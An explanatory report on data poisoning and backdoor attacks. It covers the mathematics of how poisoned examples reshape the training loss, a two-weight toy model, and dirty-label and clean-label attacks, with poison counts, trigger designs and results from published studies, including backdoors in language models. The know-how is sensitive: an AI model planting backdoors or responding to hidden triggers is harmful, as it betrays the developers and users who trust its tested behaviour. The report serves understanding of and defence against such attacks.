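# Data poisoning that plants backdoors by reshaping the training loss

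## What poisoned training data and backdoors are

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the examples a machine-learning model learns from. An attacker slips altered or invented examples into the training set, and the developer unknowingly trains a model with a fault the attacker chose. One such fault is a backdoor, which makes the model do what the attacker wants when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, and behave normally otherwise. Attackers can do this because developers gather data from sources that nobody checks item by item. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) identifies the public web as a practical way in and outside contractors as a possible one, though it notes that researchers have studied the contractor route less.

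### How training reaches a minimum

A neural network is a formula with a very large number of adjustable numbers, its parameters, written together as $\theta$. Image classifiers often have millions of them and large language models have billions. Given an input $x$, the network computes an output $F_\theta(x)$, for instance a probability for each possible label or for each possible next word. A loss function $\ell$ compares this output with the right answer $y$ and returns a number that is small when the two agree. The usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer, which comes to 0.05 for a probability of 95% and to 4.6 for a probability of 1%. The training loss is the average over all $N$ training examples:

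$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(F_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Training is a search for parameters that make $L$ small. No practical method finds the best $\theta$ for a large network exactly, so developers use gradient descent. The gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ lists the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter and points in the direction of steepest increase, and each step moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. Computing the full gradient for every step would be too slow. The training program therefore draws a small random batch $B$ of examples, a mini-batch, and steps along the average of their gradients:

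$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B}\nabla_\theta\, \ell\big(F_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, or learning rate. In this scheme a training example, whether poisoned or clean, influences the model only through its gradient in the steps where it appears.

The training loss $L(\theta)$ gives a height to each parameter setting $\theta$, and these heights form the loss surface, or loss landscape. Gradient descent moves downhill on this surface and tends to settle near a minimum, a setting where no small change lowers the loss. The connected region of low loss around a minimum is its basin. A large network has many minima with almost the same training loss, and two models from different minima can disagree on inputs that the training set does not cover.

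Curvature measures how fast the loss rises around a minimum. With a single parameter, it is the second derivative $L''$, and moving a distance $d$ from the minimum raises the loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}L''d^2$. A shift of 0.1 therefore raises the loss by about 0.005 if $L''$ is 1 and by about 0.5 if $L''$ is 100. A minimum is called sharp when its curvature is high and flat when it is low. With many parameters, the Hessian $H$, the matrix of all second derivatives, replaces $L''$, and the rise for a shift $d$ becomes $\tfrac{1}{2}d^{\top}Hd$. A minimum can then be sharp in a few directions and flat in all the others.

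An attacker who adds examples to the training set adds terms to the sum in $L$, which changes the loss surface. The developer's training program is unchanged, but it now minimizes the altered loss. If the attack works, training ends at a backdoored minimum, where the model is accurate on clean inputs and responds to the trigger.

### Triggers, and how researchers score an attack

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) imagines a face recognition system that admits employees to a building, with a pair of ordinary reading glasses as the trigger. Different people could pass for one chosen employee by wearing those glasses, while a different pair had no such effect. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Chen and colleagues write this as the probability that $f_\theta(x)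 = y^{t}$, where $y^{t}$ is the attacker's target label and $x$ is drawn from the inputs with the trigger. The attacker wants both a high attack success rate and high clean accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger.

For patterns of this general kind, adding about 50 poisoned examples to roughly 600,000 clean ones gave an attack success rate above 90%. That is a poison count of about 50 and a poison rate, the poisoned share of the training set, of about 0.008%.

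The text examples come from Souly and colleagues, whose poisoned documents each contain ordinary prose, then a trigger phrase, then randomly chosen tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes). A model trained on enough of these documents produces gibberish after the phrase and normal text otherwise. 250 documents were enough for every model they tested with this attack, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In a second version, the trigger makes the model switch from English to German. The attack success rate is then the percentage of triggered outputs that switch language, and clean accuracy is the percentage of untriggered outputs that do not. Clean accuracy here measures less than it does for a classifier, since a model could score 100% and still write badly. Souly and colleagues also tested phrases that resembled the trigger, to find out how precisely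 the model had learned it.

Attacks on classifiers also differ in how the poisoned examples are labelled. In a dirty-label attack, the poisoned examples have false labels, such as a stranger's face under the target employee's name. In a clean-label attack, a human checker would accept every label. That restriction is realistic when someone other than the attacker labels the data. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards agency, gives the example of malware detection, where anyone can submit a file but antivirus software labels it. Clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples, according to the same taxonomy.

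### Three aims

Planting a backdoor is only one possible aim of data poisoning. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, illustrates three aims with a classifier that distinguishes stop signs from speed-limit signs.

An indiscriminate attack, also called an availability attack, lowers accuracy in general. The poison shifts the classifier's decision boundary until it misreads many ordinary stop signs and the system becomes useless to its owner. A targeted attack barely changes the boundary except around a single picture, so that the model misreads one particular stop sign and nothing else. The attacker doesn't have to touch that sign, but generally has to know in advance what the picture will look like. A backdoor attack works on any stop sign, but the attacker has to attach the trigger to it. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the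 only ones in the literature that need control of both the training data and the test inputs.

All three attacks have the same mathematical form. The attacker chooses the poison, training on the mix of clean and poisoned data produces parameters $\theta^*$, and the attacker's objective is a function of $\theta^*$. An indiscriminate attack aims to maximise the loss on clean inputs. A targeted attack aims to minimise the sum of two losses, one on clean inputs with their true labels and one on the chosen input with the attacker's label. A backdoor attack aims to minimise the same sum, with triggered inputs in place of the chosen one. The loss on clean inputs is included to conceal the attack. *Truth Serum* (2022) added another aim, poisoning a model so that it leaks other people's training data, but this involves no trigger and is outside the scope of this report.

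### What the attacker can touch

Studies of backdoors make widely different assumptions about the attacker, from access to the data alone to control of the entire training process. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) describes this range and argues that inconsistent experiments have made comparisons between attacks misleading. Three levels of access matter for interpreting the results.

An attacker with data-only access can only add or alter some training examples. The developer chooses the architecture, step size, order of the examples and random starting point. Chen and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows neither the model nor the rest of the training set. Many others assume that the attacker has partial knowledge and crafts the poison on a stand-in model (the surrogate), hoping it will also work on the model the developer trains later (the victim).

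An attacker who controls the training procedure as well as the data has far more options. An attacker can have this control when a customer pays an outside firm to train a model. The firm can change the loss function or the batch size, and can restart training if the model doesn't learn the backdoor. Cinà and colleagues observe that the customer never learns what data the firm used.

The last level is access to the finished weights (the trained parameters). The attacker edits an existing model or replaces one in a public repository. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that can put a backdoor into any given classifier without seeing its training data.

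What a result proves depends on the attacker's access. An attacker who controls training or weights can show that a given network has a backdoored minimum, but not that ordinary training on poisoned data would reach it. Similarly, a defence that fails against a malicious trainer may still be good enough against someone who can only contribute data. This report covers data-only attacks and notes where a result required more access.

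### From support vector machines to neural networks

NIST dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a program that generated signatures for computer worms. Later attacks targeted spam filters. In one, the poisoned training data was spam padded with long runs of words from legitimate mail, which led the filter to block messages people wanted.

The attack that set the mathematical pattern came in 2012, when Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, treated the poisoned example as something to optimise. A support vector machine separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them, subject to a penalty for points on the wrong side. Its training problem is convex, so there are no inferior minima in which to get stuck, and the solution shifts smoothly when a training point moves a little. An attacker can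 therefore calculate the effect of moving one. Biggio and colleagues looked for the attack point $x_c$, with a fixed label, that maximises the loss on $m$ held-out examples:

$$\max_{x_c}\; \sum_{k=1}^{m} \max\big(0,\; 1 - y_k f_{x_c}(x_k)\big)$$

Here $f_{x_c}$ is the classifier trained on the clean data plus the attack point, and each $y_k$ is +1 or −1. The procedure copies an example from one class, flips its label, and computes how the held-out loss would change with each pixel. It then moves the pixels a small step in the direction that raises the loss, recomputes the classifier, and repeats until the increase is negligible.

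They tried this on pairs of handwritten digits (7 and 1, 9 and 8, 4 and 0) with 100 training images. In the runs they show, a single attack point raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The procedure starts from an ordinary mislabelled digit, so the error at the first step shows the effect of the false label alone. Optimising the point raised the error much further. It also straightened the bottom stroke of the mislabelled 7 until the digit resembled a 1.

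This result needs some discounting, partly because the runs were illustrative. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) reports the same single-point figures and adds that, in the test with several attack points, the attacker had to control at least 4–6% of the training data to reach an error of 15–20%. The training sets were tiny and the variance was high. Biggio and colleagues also assumed that the attacker knows the training data, which they call generally unrealistic. They suggest that an attacker could in practice use a surrogate set from the same distribution.

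The method did not carry over easily to deep networks, whose loss surfaces are not convex. In 2017, researchers built the first neural-network backdoors without the calculation, by putting the trigger directly into training images and giving those images the attacker's chosen label. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, assumed an attacker who runs the training, while Chen and colleagues assumed one who only supplies data.

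### Why an ordinary test set misses a backdoor

Developers normally test a model on held-out examples from the same source as its training data. This usually detects an indiscriminate attack, which aims to lower accuracy, but it does not detect a backdoor. If a fraction $q$ of the test inputs contain the trigger, even a perfectly effective backdoor can lower the measured accuracy by at most $q$, and an attacker will pick a trigger for which $q$ is practically zero. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that has an outside firm train its loan classifier. The bank can confirm on past applications that the classifier is accurate, but it will not discover that a certain change in the last digits of the requested amount guarantees approval.

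A backdoor could still show up indirectly if learning it made the model worse at its ordinary work. But large networks mostly have spare capacity, and Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* that they can memorise poisoned examples without a significant loss on benign ones. In *Sleeper Agent*, Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021) tested a data-only attack that altered 1% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The attack success rate was 85%. The poisoned models averaged 92.16% accuracy on clean images, against 92.31% for models trained on clean data, a difference of about 15 images in a test set of 10,000. A developer would not notice this difference without a clean version of the model for comparison.

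A tester who knew the trigger could add it to some test inputs. Otherwise, the tester would have to search for it, and a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens allows $8 \times 10^{15}$ possible three-token phrases. The tester may also not know what misbehaviour to look for.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for certain simple kinds of model and under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can tell their backdoored model from an honestly trained one, even with access to the weights and training data. However, their attacker controls the training procedure and tampers with its random numbers, leaving the data unchanged. They doubt that poisoned data could make a backdoor this hard to detect, because statistical methods for detecting poisoned data already exist.

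## How poisoned examples change the loss surface

### The loss as a weighted sum

Let $\varepsilon$ be the poison rate. The training loss is an average over all examples, so it splits into an average over the clean ones, $L_c$, and an average over the poisoned ones, $L_p$:

$$L(\theta) = (1-\varepsilon)\,L_c(\theta) + \varepsilon\,L_p(\theta)$$

The first term is the surface the developer meant to train on, scaled down slightly, and scaling doesn't move a minimum. The second term is low where the model gives the poisoned examples the attacker's labels and high where it does not, so it tilts the surface towards settings that suit the attacker. Slopes and curvatures combine with the same weights. The gradient is $(1-\varepsilon)\nabla L_c + \varepsilon\nabla L_p$ and the Hessian is $(1-\varepsilon)H_c + \varepsilon H_p$. (Clean and poisoned gradients can differ in size and direction, which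 *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) uses as the starting point for a defence; a later section covers detection.)

For $\theta$ to be a minimum of the combined loss, the two slopes have to cancel,

$$\nabla L_c(\theta) = -\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\,\nabla L_p(\theta),$$

and the surface must not curve downwards in any direction. At a poison rate of 1%, the clean slope at such a point is only 1/99 of the poison slope. A small amount of poison can therefore produce a minimum only where the clean surface is already nearly level, unless the poisoned examples have very large gradients.

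How far the poison moves an existing minimum depends on the clean curvature. Take a clean minimum and a single direction leading away from it, and treat both losses as parabolas along that direction. If the clean loss has curvature $h$ there, and the poison loss has slope $g$ and curvature $k$, the combined minimum lies at a distance

$$d = \frac{-\varepsilon g}{(1-\varepsilon)h + \varepsilon k}.$$

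When $h$ is large, $d$ is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon$, and poisoning 1% of the data barely moves the model. When $h$ is zero, $\varepsilon$ cancels, so $d = -g/k$ however few poisoned examples there are.

There is also a limit on how much the poison can cost on clean data. Let $\theta_c$ be the best setting for the clean examples and $\theta^*$ the best for the mixture. Since $\theta^*$ does at least as well on the mixture as $\theta_c$ does, and no loss is negative,

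$$L_c(\theta^*) - L_c(\theta_c) \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\,L_p(\theta_c).$$

If a cleanly trained model gives the attacker's labels a probability of 1%, then $L_p(\theta_c)$ is 4.6, and a 1% poison rate raises the clean training loss by at most about 0.05. This bound applies to the best possible $\theta^*$, which gradient descent may not find, but it explains why a model trained with a low poison rate can easily still perform well on clean data.

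### A model with two weights

A minimal example is a classifier with two inputs and two weights. The first input, $x_1$, is the class signal and equals the true label, +1 or −1. The second, $x_2$, is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The model computes the score $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and predicts the class from its sign. The training loss is half the squared difference between the score and the label.

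On 990 clean examples, all with $x_2 = 0$, the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(w_1-1)^2$. It doesn't depend on $w_2$, so every point with $w_1 = 1$ is a minimum, and the surface is a valley with a flat floor along $w_2$.

The attacker now adds 10 examples with $x_1 = +1$, $x_2 = 1$ and the false label −1. The loss becomes

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\,0.99\,(w_1-1)^2 + 0.01\,(w_1+w_2+1)^2\,\big].$$

Both squares are zero only at $w_1 = 1$, $w_2 = -2$. The clean loss is still zero there, so the point lies in the old valley. A triggered input from class +1 scores $1 - 2 = -1$ and one from class −1 scores $-1 - 2 = -3$, so the model assigns every triggered input to class −1, which makes this point a backdoored minimum.

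The curvature along $w_2$ is 0.01, against 1 along $w_1$. The poison has turned a flat floor into a very gently sloping one. (Whether backdoored minima in real networks are unusually sharp or flat is a question for measurement, which a later section takes up. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) derives a curvature spike that grows with the square of the poison's effect, but that is curvature with respect to the input, not the parameters.)

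Gradient descent learns the backdoor slowly because the loss slopes gently toward it. If training starts from the clean solution $w_1 = 1$, $w_2 = 0$, with the full training set in every step and a step size of 0.1, the loss is initially 0.02 and its slope is 0.02 in both weights, so both begin to fall. The clean examples soon stop $w_1$ near 0.98, where the clean loss is only 0.0002. The clean loss doesn't depend on $w_2$, so $w_2$ keeps falling. An error in $w_1$ halves about every 7 steps, while the remaining distance in $w_2$ halves about every 700. After roughly 700 steps, $w_2$ passes −1 and the model starts to classify triggered inputs from class +1 as −1. With one poisoned example in 1,000, the minimum would be the same, but the curvature would be a tenth as large and the halving time would be about 7,000 steps.

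So without weight decay, the poison rate in this model affects how fast training reaches the backdoor but not where it is. Weight decay adds a standard penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$, which pulls weights towards zero. The clean data don't constrain $w_2$, so only the poisoned examples counteract this pull on it. With $w_1$ close to 1, the minimum moves to about $w_2 = -2\varepsilon/(\varepsilon+\lambda)$. At a poison rate of 1%, any $\lambda$ above about 0.01 keeps triggered inputs from class +1 on the correct side.

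When a model is trained on the negative log probability, poisoned examples that it has not yet learned can also dominate the gradient once it fits the clean data well. The gradient of an example's loss with respect to its label's score has size $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that label. Late in training, a model might give 99.9% to the right label on clean examples and 1% to the attacker's label on poisoned ones. If 1% of the data is poisoned, the clean examples then contribute about 0.001 to the average size of this gradient, and the poisoned examples contribute about 0.01.

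### Taking the valley away

The attack depends on $x_2$ being inactive in the clean data. If $x_2$ is instead +1 or −1 equally often in both classes, it still carries no information about the label, but a model that uses it now makes errors on clean examples. The clean loss becomes $\tfrac{1}{2}[(w_1-1)^2 + w_2^2]$, and the same 1% of poison moves the minimum only to about $w_1 = 0.98$, $w_2 = -0.02$. A triggered input from class +1 scores 0.96, so the attack fails. To flip the prediction, the attacker would need a poison rate above one third, which would also make the model misclassify half of the clean inputs.

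Real data lie between these two cases, since most directions in the input vary a little. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) analyze this middle case for linear classifiers with weight decay in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*. Their clean data form two bell-shaped clouds, one for each class, with the same covariance matrix $C$, which records how much the data vary in each direction. In their data-only, dirty-label attack, the attacker takes a share of the training examples from one class, adds a trigger of strength $\alpha$ in a direction $v$, and flips the labels. For squared loss and a trigger unrelated to the difference between the classes, they prove that the best direction for the attacker is the one in which the clean data vary least. If the variance in that direction is $s^2$, the trigger's effect on the learned weights increases with $1/(\lambda + \tau s^2)$, where $\tau$ is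 a constant of the problem and $s^2 = 0$ corresponds to the flat valley.

*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) uses bounds on prediction error to reach a similar conclusion, that the best trigger direction is the one in which the density of the clean data falls fastest. It also finds that the size of the smallest effective trigger depends on the clean data's distribution.

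The title result of Flynn and colleagues concerns strength. An attacker's trigger may have a size limit in use, such as a sticker on a road sign, but the attacker can exaggerate it in the training data. One would expect a bolder training trigger to teach the model a stronger association. The two-weight model shows why it doesn't. If the poisoned examples have $x_2 = a$ instead of 1, then with weight decay and $w_1$ near 1 the second weight settles at about

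$$w_2 = \frac{-2\varepsilon a}{\lambda + \varepsilon a^2}.$$

The weight grows with the trigger strength $a$ until $a = \sqrt{\lambda/\varepsilon}$, then shrinks, because a large input needs only a small weight to produce the attacker's label. Flynn and colleagues obtain the same form, $\alpha/(c + k\alpha^2)$ with constants $c$ and $k$, and prove that a finite best strength exists for a wider class of losses. They also find that clean accuracy rises with the strength of the training trigger, because poisoned examples that are easy to fit disturb the rest of the model less.

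In tests on two classes of CIFAR-10 with 5% poison, logistic regression followed the predicted curves closely. A ResNet-18, a standard deep image classifier, showed the same three patterns over 25 runs: rising clean accuracy, an attack success rate that peaked and then fell, and greater success along low-variance directions. The theory does not cover deep networks, so the ResNet runs are only empirical evidence that the patterns carry over to them. To choose the best direction, an attacker has to know the covariance of data that someone else collected.

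### Spare capacity as the condition for a backdoor

The two versions of the toy model differ in whether the classifier can represent an extra rule besides the correct one. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) identify this extra capacity as the exact condition for a backdoor. In their setup, a developer has a fixed class of classifiers, one of which labels all clean data correctly, and always picks a classifier with the fewest errors on the training set. The attacker adds examples with the trigger and a false label, and the trigger must not change an example's correct label.

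Their measure, the memorization capacity, is the largest number $k$ of separate sets of inputs such that, for every way of assigning labels to those sets, the class contains a classifier that gives them those labels and still agrees with the correct classifier on clean data with probability 1. If the sets are the inputs that a permitted trigger produces, a capacity of at least 1 guarantees that a backdoor attack exists, and a capacity of 0 guarantees that none does. With a capacity of $k$, the attacker can plant $k$ backdoors at once, each with its own trigger.

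For linear classifiers, the capacity is at least $d - s$ when the inputs have $d$ dimensions but the clean data occupy only an $s$-dimensional subspace. In the two-weight model, $d = 2$ and $s = 1$, which leaves room for one backdoor. When $x_2$ varies in the clean data, a triggered input from class +1 is identical to some clean inputs, so no classifier can misclassify it while classifying those clean inputs correctly. More generally, linear classifiers through the origin have zero capacity when the clean data fill a solid convex region around the origin.

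With enough spare dimensions, the attacker doesn't need to know where the clean data lie. Manoj and Blum show that a random direction works as a trigger with high probability if $d$ exceeds a constant times $s\log(s/\delta)/\gamma^2$, where $\gamma$ is the margin between the classes and $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure. This works because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to any given small subspace.

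The theorem also gives a poison count. A sufficient number of poisoned examples is of the order of

$$\frac{\mathrm{VC} + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon_{\text{adv}}},$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{adv}}$ is the share of triggered inputs on which the attack may fail and VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. The size of the clean training set does not appear. A developer who collects ten times as much clean data lowers the poison rate tenfold and gains no protection.

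That result depends on the strong assumptions that some classifier fits the clean and poisoned data perfectly and that the training method finds such a classifier. The formula also gives no usable number for a large neural network, because the network's VC dimension is enormous, and Manoj and Blum acknowledge that arguments of this kind do not explain how neural networks generalise. The theorem makes it plausible that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data, but only experiments can show how many a real model needs.

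They also give a case in which the developer can detect the poisoning. If the trigger is no longer than the margin $\gamma$ and the developer caps the length of the weight vector at $1/\gamma$, the model cannot perfectly fit a sufficiently poisoned training set, and the developer can tell from the leftover error that something is wrong. In the two-weight model the margin is 1, so the cap is also 1. The clean solution $(1, 0)$ has length 1 and is allowed, while the backdoored solution $(1, -2)$ has length 2.24 and exceeds the cap. This works only if the developer knows that honest data would have allowed a perfect fit.

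### Parameter settings that poison cannot reach

Where the attacker's goal conflicts with the clean data, the poison rate does matter, and for some models there is a sharp threshold. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, start from a target setting $w$ that the attacker would like training to produce. They call $w$ reachable if some set of poisoned examples brings the combined gradient at $w$ to zero. With $r = \varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$, the number of poisoned examples per clean one, the condition is

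$$\nabla L_c(w) + r\,\nabla L_p(w) = 0.$$

For logistic regression, a linear classifier trained on the negative log probability, they turn this into a number by looking only at the slope along $w$ itself, that is, at how the loss changes as the weight vector gets longer. An example with margin $t$ (its score times its label, positive if the model is right) contributes a slope of $-t/(1+e^t)$. If the model is wrong, the slope is positive and can be arbitrarily large. If it is right, the slope is negative but never falls below about −0.28, because the loss flattens out once the model is safely right. Each poisoned example can thus offset at most 0.28 of the clean slope, and the attacker needs

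$$r \ge \tau = \max\left(\frac{w^{\top}\nabla L_c(w)}{0.28},\; 0\right).$$

Below $\tau$, no poisoned examples can make training end at $w$. If $w$ misclassifies every clean example with a margin of −1, the clean slope is 0.73 and $\tau$ is 2.6, so the attacker must supply 2.6 poisoned examples for each clean one. Least-squares regression has no such threshold. Its gradient grows without limit as an example gets further from the fit, so a single extreme point can outweigh any amount of clean data.

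Lu and colleagues find the poison with a method they call gradient canceling. The attacker fixes the target $w$, computes the clean gradient there, and starts from a random sample of clean examples with their labels. The attacker then uses gradient descent to adjust the features of those examples to minimise $\tfrac{1}{2}\|\nabla L_c(w) + r\nabla L_p(w)\|^2$. This requires the training data and the architecture, but the attacker does not control training. On a toy problem with 200 points and two inputs, the method reduced logistic regression's accuracy from 100% to 0% when $r$ was at least $\tau$, and not otherwise.

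In the image experiments, the target models were made by directly corrupting the weights of clean models. Models were then retrained from scratch on the mixture. The table gives the drop in test accuracy in percentage points.

| Data and model | Clean accuracy (%) | Drop at the target | $\tau$ | Drop at $r=0.03$ | Drop at $r=0.1$ | Drop at $r=1$ | Drop at $r=\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
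| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.35 | 70.87 | 1.15 | 22.97 | 63.83 | 67.01 | 69.66 |
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 99.13 | 24.78 | 0.98 | 9.55 | 20.10 | 23.80 | 23.77 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.95 | 21.69 | 1.29 | 13.73 | 16.40 | 18.33 | 19.98 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 66.65 | 24.77 | 1.08 | 13.22 | 16.11 | 20.15 | 22.79 |

To match the CIFAR-10 target, the attacker would have to supply 56% of the training set. Yet at $r = 0.03$ (a poison rate of 2.9%), the retrained model already had almost two thirds of the target's drop. This is possible because the threshold applies only to reaching the exact target parameters, and training can end at different parameters that are nearly as bad. For neural networks, exceeding $\tau$ is necessary but not sufficient for reaching the target. The thresholds in the table come from the two-class formula, which predicted the results better. The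 formula that Lu and colleagues prove for many classes gives thresholds about 4 times lower on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and about 11 times lower on TinyImageNet.

The poisoned images in these tests were also unrealistic, because the method could push pixel values outside the range of the clean data. When Lu and colleagues clipped the values to that range, the drop for logistic regression at $r = 0.1$ shrank from 63.83 points to 26.77.

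All of these are indiscriminate attacks, whose targets do badly on clean data, whereas a backdoored target does well on it. If $w$ classifies every clean example correctly, every clean slope along $w$ is negative, and the same formula gives $\tau = 0$. For a linear classifier, an attacker free to choose any poisoned inputs can then reach such a target at any poison rate above zero. An attacker restricted to plausible images or honest labels may need a higher rate, but the obstacle that protects clean accuracy does not prevent a backdoor.

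### In what sense the attacker plants a minimum

In the two-weight model, the setting $w_1 = 1$, $w_2 = -2$ is already a minimum of the clean loss. Under Lu and colleagues' definition, it is reachable without poison, as is every other point on the valley floor. The poison changes how likely training is to end there. On clean data the slope along $w_2$ is exactly zero, so $w_2$ keeps its random starting value. If developers draw starting values from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, $w_2$ will almost never start below −1, where triggered inputs begin to flip, because that is more than ten standard deviations out. With the poison, training moves $w_2$ to −2 from every starting point.

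In a model with spare capacity, many solutions fit the clean data equally well, and poison mostly changes which of them training finds rather than adding a new one. Where the clean data do constrain the relevant direction, poison has to move the minimum away from the clean solution, which lowers clean accuracy. The negligible loss of clean accuracy in the Sleeper Agent tests looks much more like the first case. It doesn't rule out other explanations, because a deep network's loss surface is not convex, and poison could also create a separate basin that the clean surface lacks. None of the theorems above describes the path that gradient descent takes across such a surface.

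Because the poisoned examples selected a minimum of the clean loss, deleting them afterwards does not by itself remove the backdoor. Suppose the developer finds and deletes all ten, then continues training from $(1, -2)$ on the 990 clean examples. The clean loss and its gradient are already zero there, so the weights don't change and the backdoor stays. Weight decay would gradually shrink $w_2$, as would training on correctly labelled examples that contain the trigger.

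## Attacks that put the trigger into the training examples

The ten poisoned examples for the two-weight model contained the trigger and had the label the attacker wanted. The first attacks on neural networks used the same method.

### A stamped patch and a false label

In 2017, Gu and colleagues first tested their attack on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Their trigger was one bright pixel, or a small pattern of them, in the bottom right corner, which is dark in the clean images. In one version, they labeled each stamped training image as the next digit up. The trained network gave more than 99% of stamped test images the attacker's label, and its error on clean images was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for a network trained on clean images. The attack still worked when stamped images made up only 10% of the training set.

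They then built a road-sign detector with stickers about the size of a Post-it note as triggers. The detector classified 90.3% of stop signs with a yellow square on them as speed-limit signs. Its average clean accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% without the attack. They give no poison rate for this test. The detector also misread a photograph of a real stop sign with a real Post-it note on it. Average accuracy hides some of the damage. When the sticker was a picture of a bomb, clean accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, so a buyer who checked each class separately might have become suspicious.

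In some of the digit runs, Gu and colleagues, who controlled training, had to change the step size and batch size to get the network to learn the backdoor. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) showed in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* that the attack can work without this control. They repeated it on CIFAR-10 by altering only the data, and found it very effective with about 75 poisoned images out of 50,000 (0.15%).

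A person inspecting one of these images would see a picture of something else labelled "bird", with a small black-and-white square in the corner. Finding one is not hard either. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to sort a training set by loss. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 of the 100 poisoned ones, while a random draw of 300 would contain fewer than one on average.

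### A trigger blended into the whole image

Chen and colleagues, also in 2017, tried to make the trigger hard to see. They mixed a key pattern $k$ into the whole image $x$:

$$x' = \alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$$

An attacker can use a low blend ratio $\alpha$ in the training set, where someone may inspect the images, and a higher one at test time. With a pattern of random noise at a training ratio of 0.2 and a test ratio of 0.5, 115 poisoned faces gave an attack success rate of 97.43%. Clean accuracy was 97.82%, against 97.83% for an unpoisoned model. The poison rate was about 0.02% across the whole training set but much higher within the target's class, because the data covered 1,283 people with fewer than 470 images each on average.

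At a ratio of 0.2, a blended Hello Kitty cartoon is clearly visible, like a watermark, while the noise pattern is hard to notice. The labels are still false, but an inspector would find an ordinary-looking photograph of the wrong person among 1,283 strangers much harder to spot than a mislabelled bird.

The same method works with accessories. Chen and colleagues blended purple sunglasses into 57 training faces at a ratio of 0.2, and test faces with the sunglasses edited in at full strength then passed as the target more than 90% of the time. With large black-framed glasses, which cover less of the face, the same number of poisoned images worked only 7.25% of the time. The attack was less reliable when people wore real glasses in front of a camera. The poison had to include real photographs as well as edited ones. With real sunglasses, the success rate reached 100% for two of the five volunteers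 after 40 poisoned images, but was still below 100% for the others after 200.

### Why training picks up the trigger

On the poisoned examples, the trigger predicts the attacker's label perfectly. It is also much simpler than the natural features of a bird or a face, because it looks nearly the same every time. In a linear model, an example's gradient is its error multiplied by its input. If 100 poisoned images contain an identical patch and have similar errors, their gradients all push the patch's weights in the same direction but partly cancel on other weights, because the rest of each image is different. A convolutional network can detect a fixed patch with a single small filter. Gu and colleagues found filters dedicated to the trigger in the first layer of their digit networks. They found no such filters in the road-sign network, where the sticker appears at many sizes and angles, but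 three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer responded only when the trigger was present.

However, a model does not learn to use a feature that perfectly predicts the label if its output is already correct without that feature. In the two-weight model, suppose the attacker stamps the trigger on examples from class −1 and keeps their correct label. Each such example has $x_1 = -1$ and $x_2 = 1$. At the clean solution $w_1 = 1$, $w_2 = 0$, its score is already −1, so the error and the gradient are both zero and $w_2$ does not change. In the earlier attacks, the false label created an error that the model could remove only by using the trigger.

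Turner and colleagues found the same thing on CIFAR-10 when they stamped the trigger on correctly labelled images of the target class and changed nothing else. Even when they stamped a quarter of the class, 1,250 images, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten possible target classes.

### Correct labels on weakened images

The solution was to make the poisoned images hard to classify without making them look wrong. One method used a generative adversarial network, a model that produces realistic images from short lists of numbers. It found the lists that best reproduced a target-class image and an image from another class, moved a fifth of the way from the first list towards the second, and generated the image at that point.

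The other method, which worked better, used a surrogate classifier with fixed parameters $\theta$. It looks for the change to an image $x$ with correct label $y$ that most increases the surrogate's loss, within a size limit $r$:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{\|x'-x\| \le r}\; \ell\big(F_\theta(x'),\, y\big)$$

The attacker then adds the trigger and keeps the label $y$. Turner and colleagues set $r$ to 300 for pixel values from 0 to 255. If the change is spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, this limit lets each value change by about 5. All the images they inspected at this limit still matched their labels.

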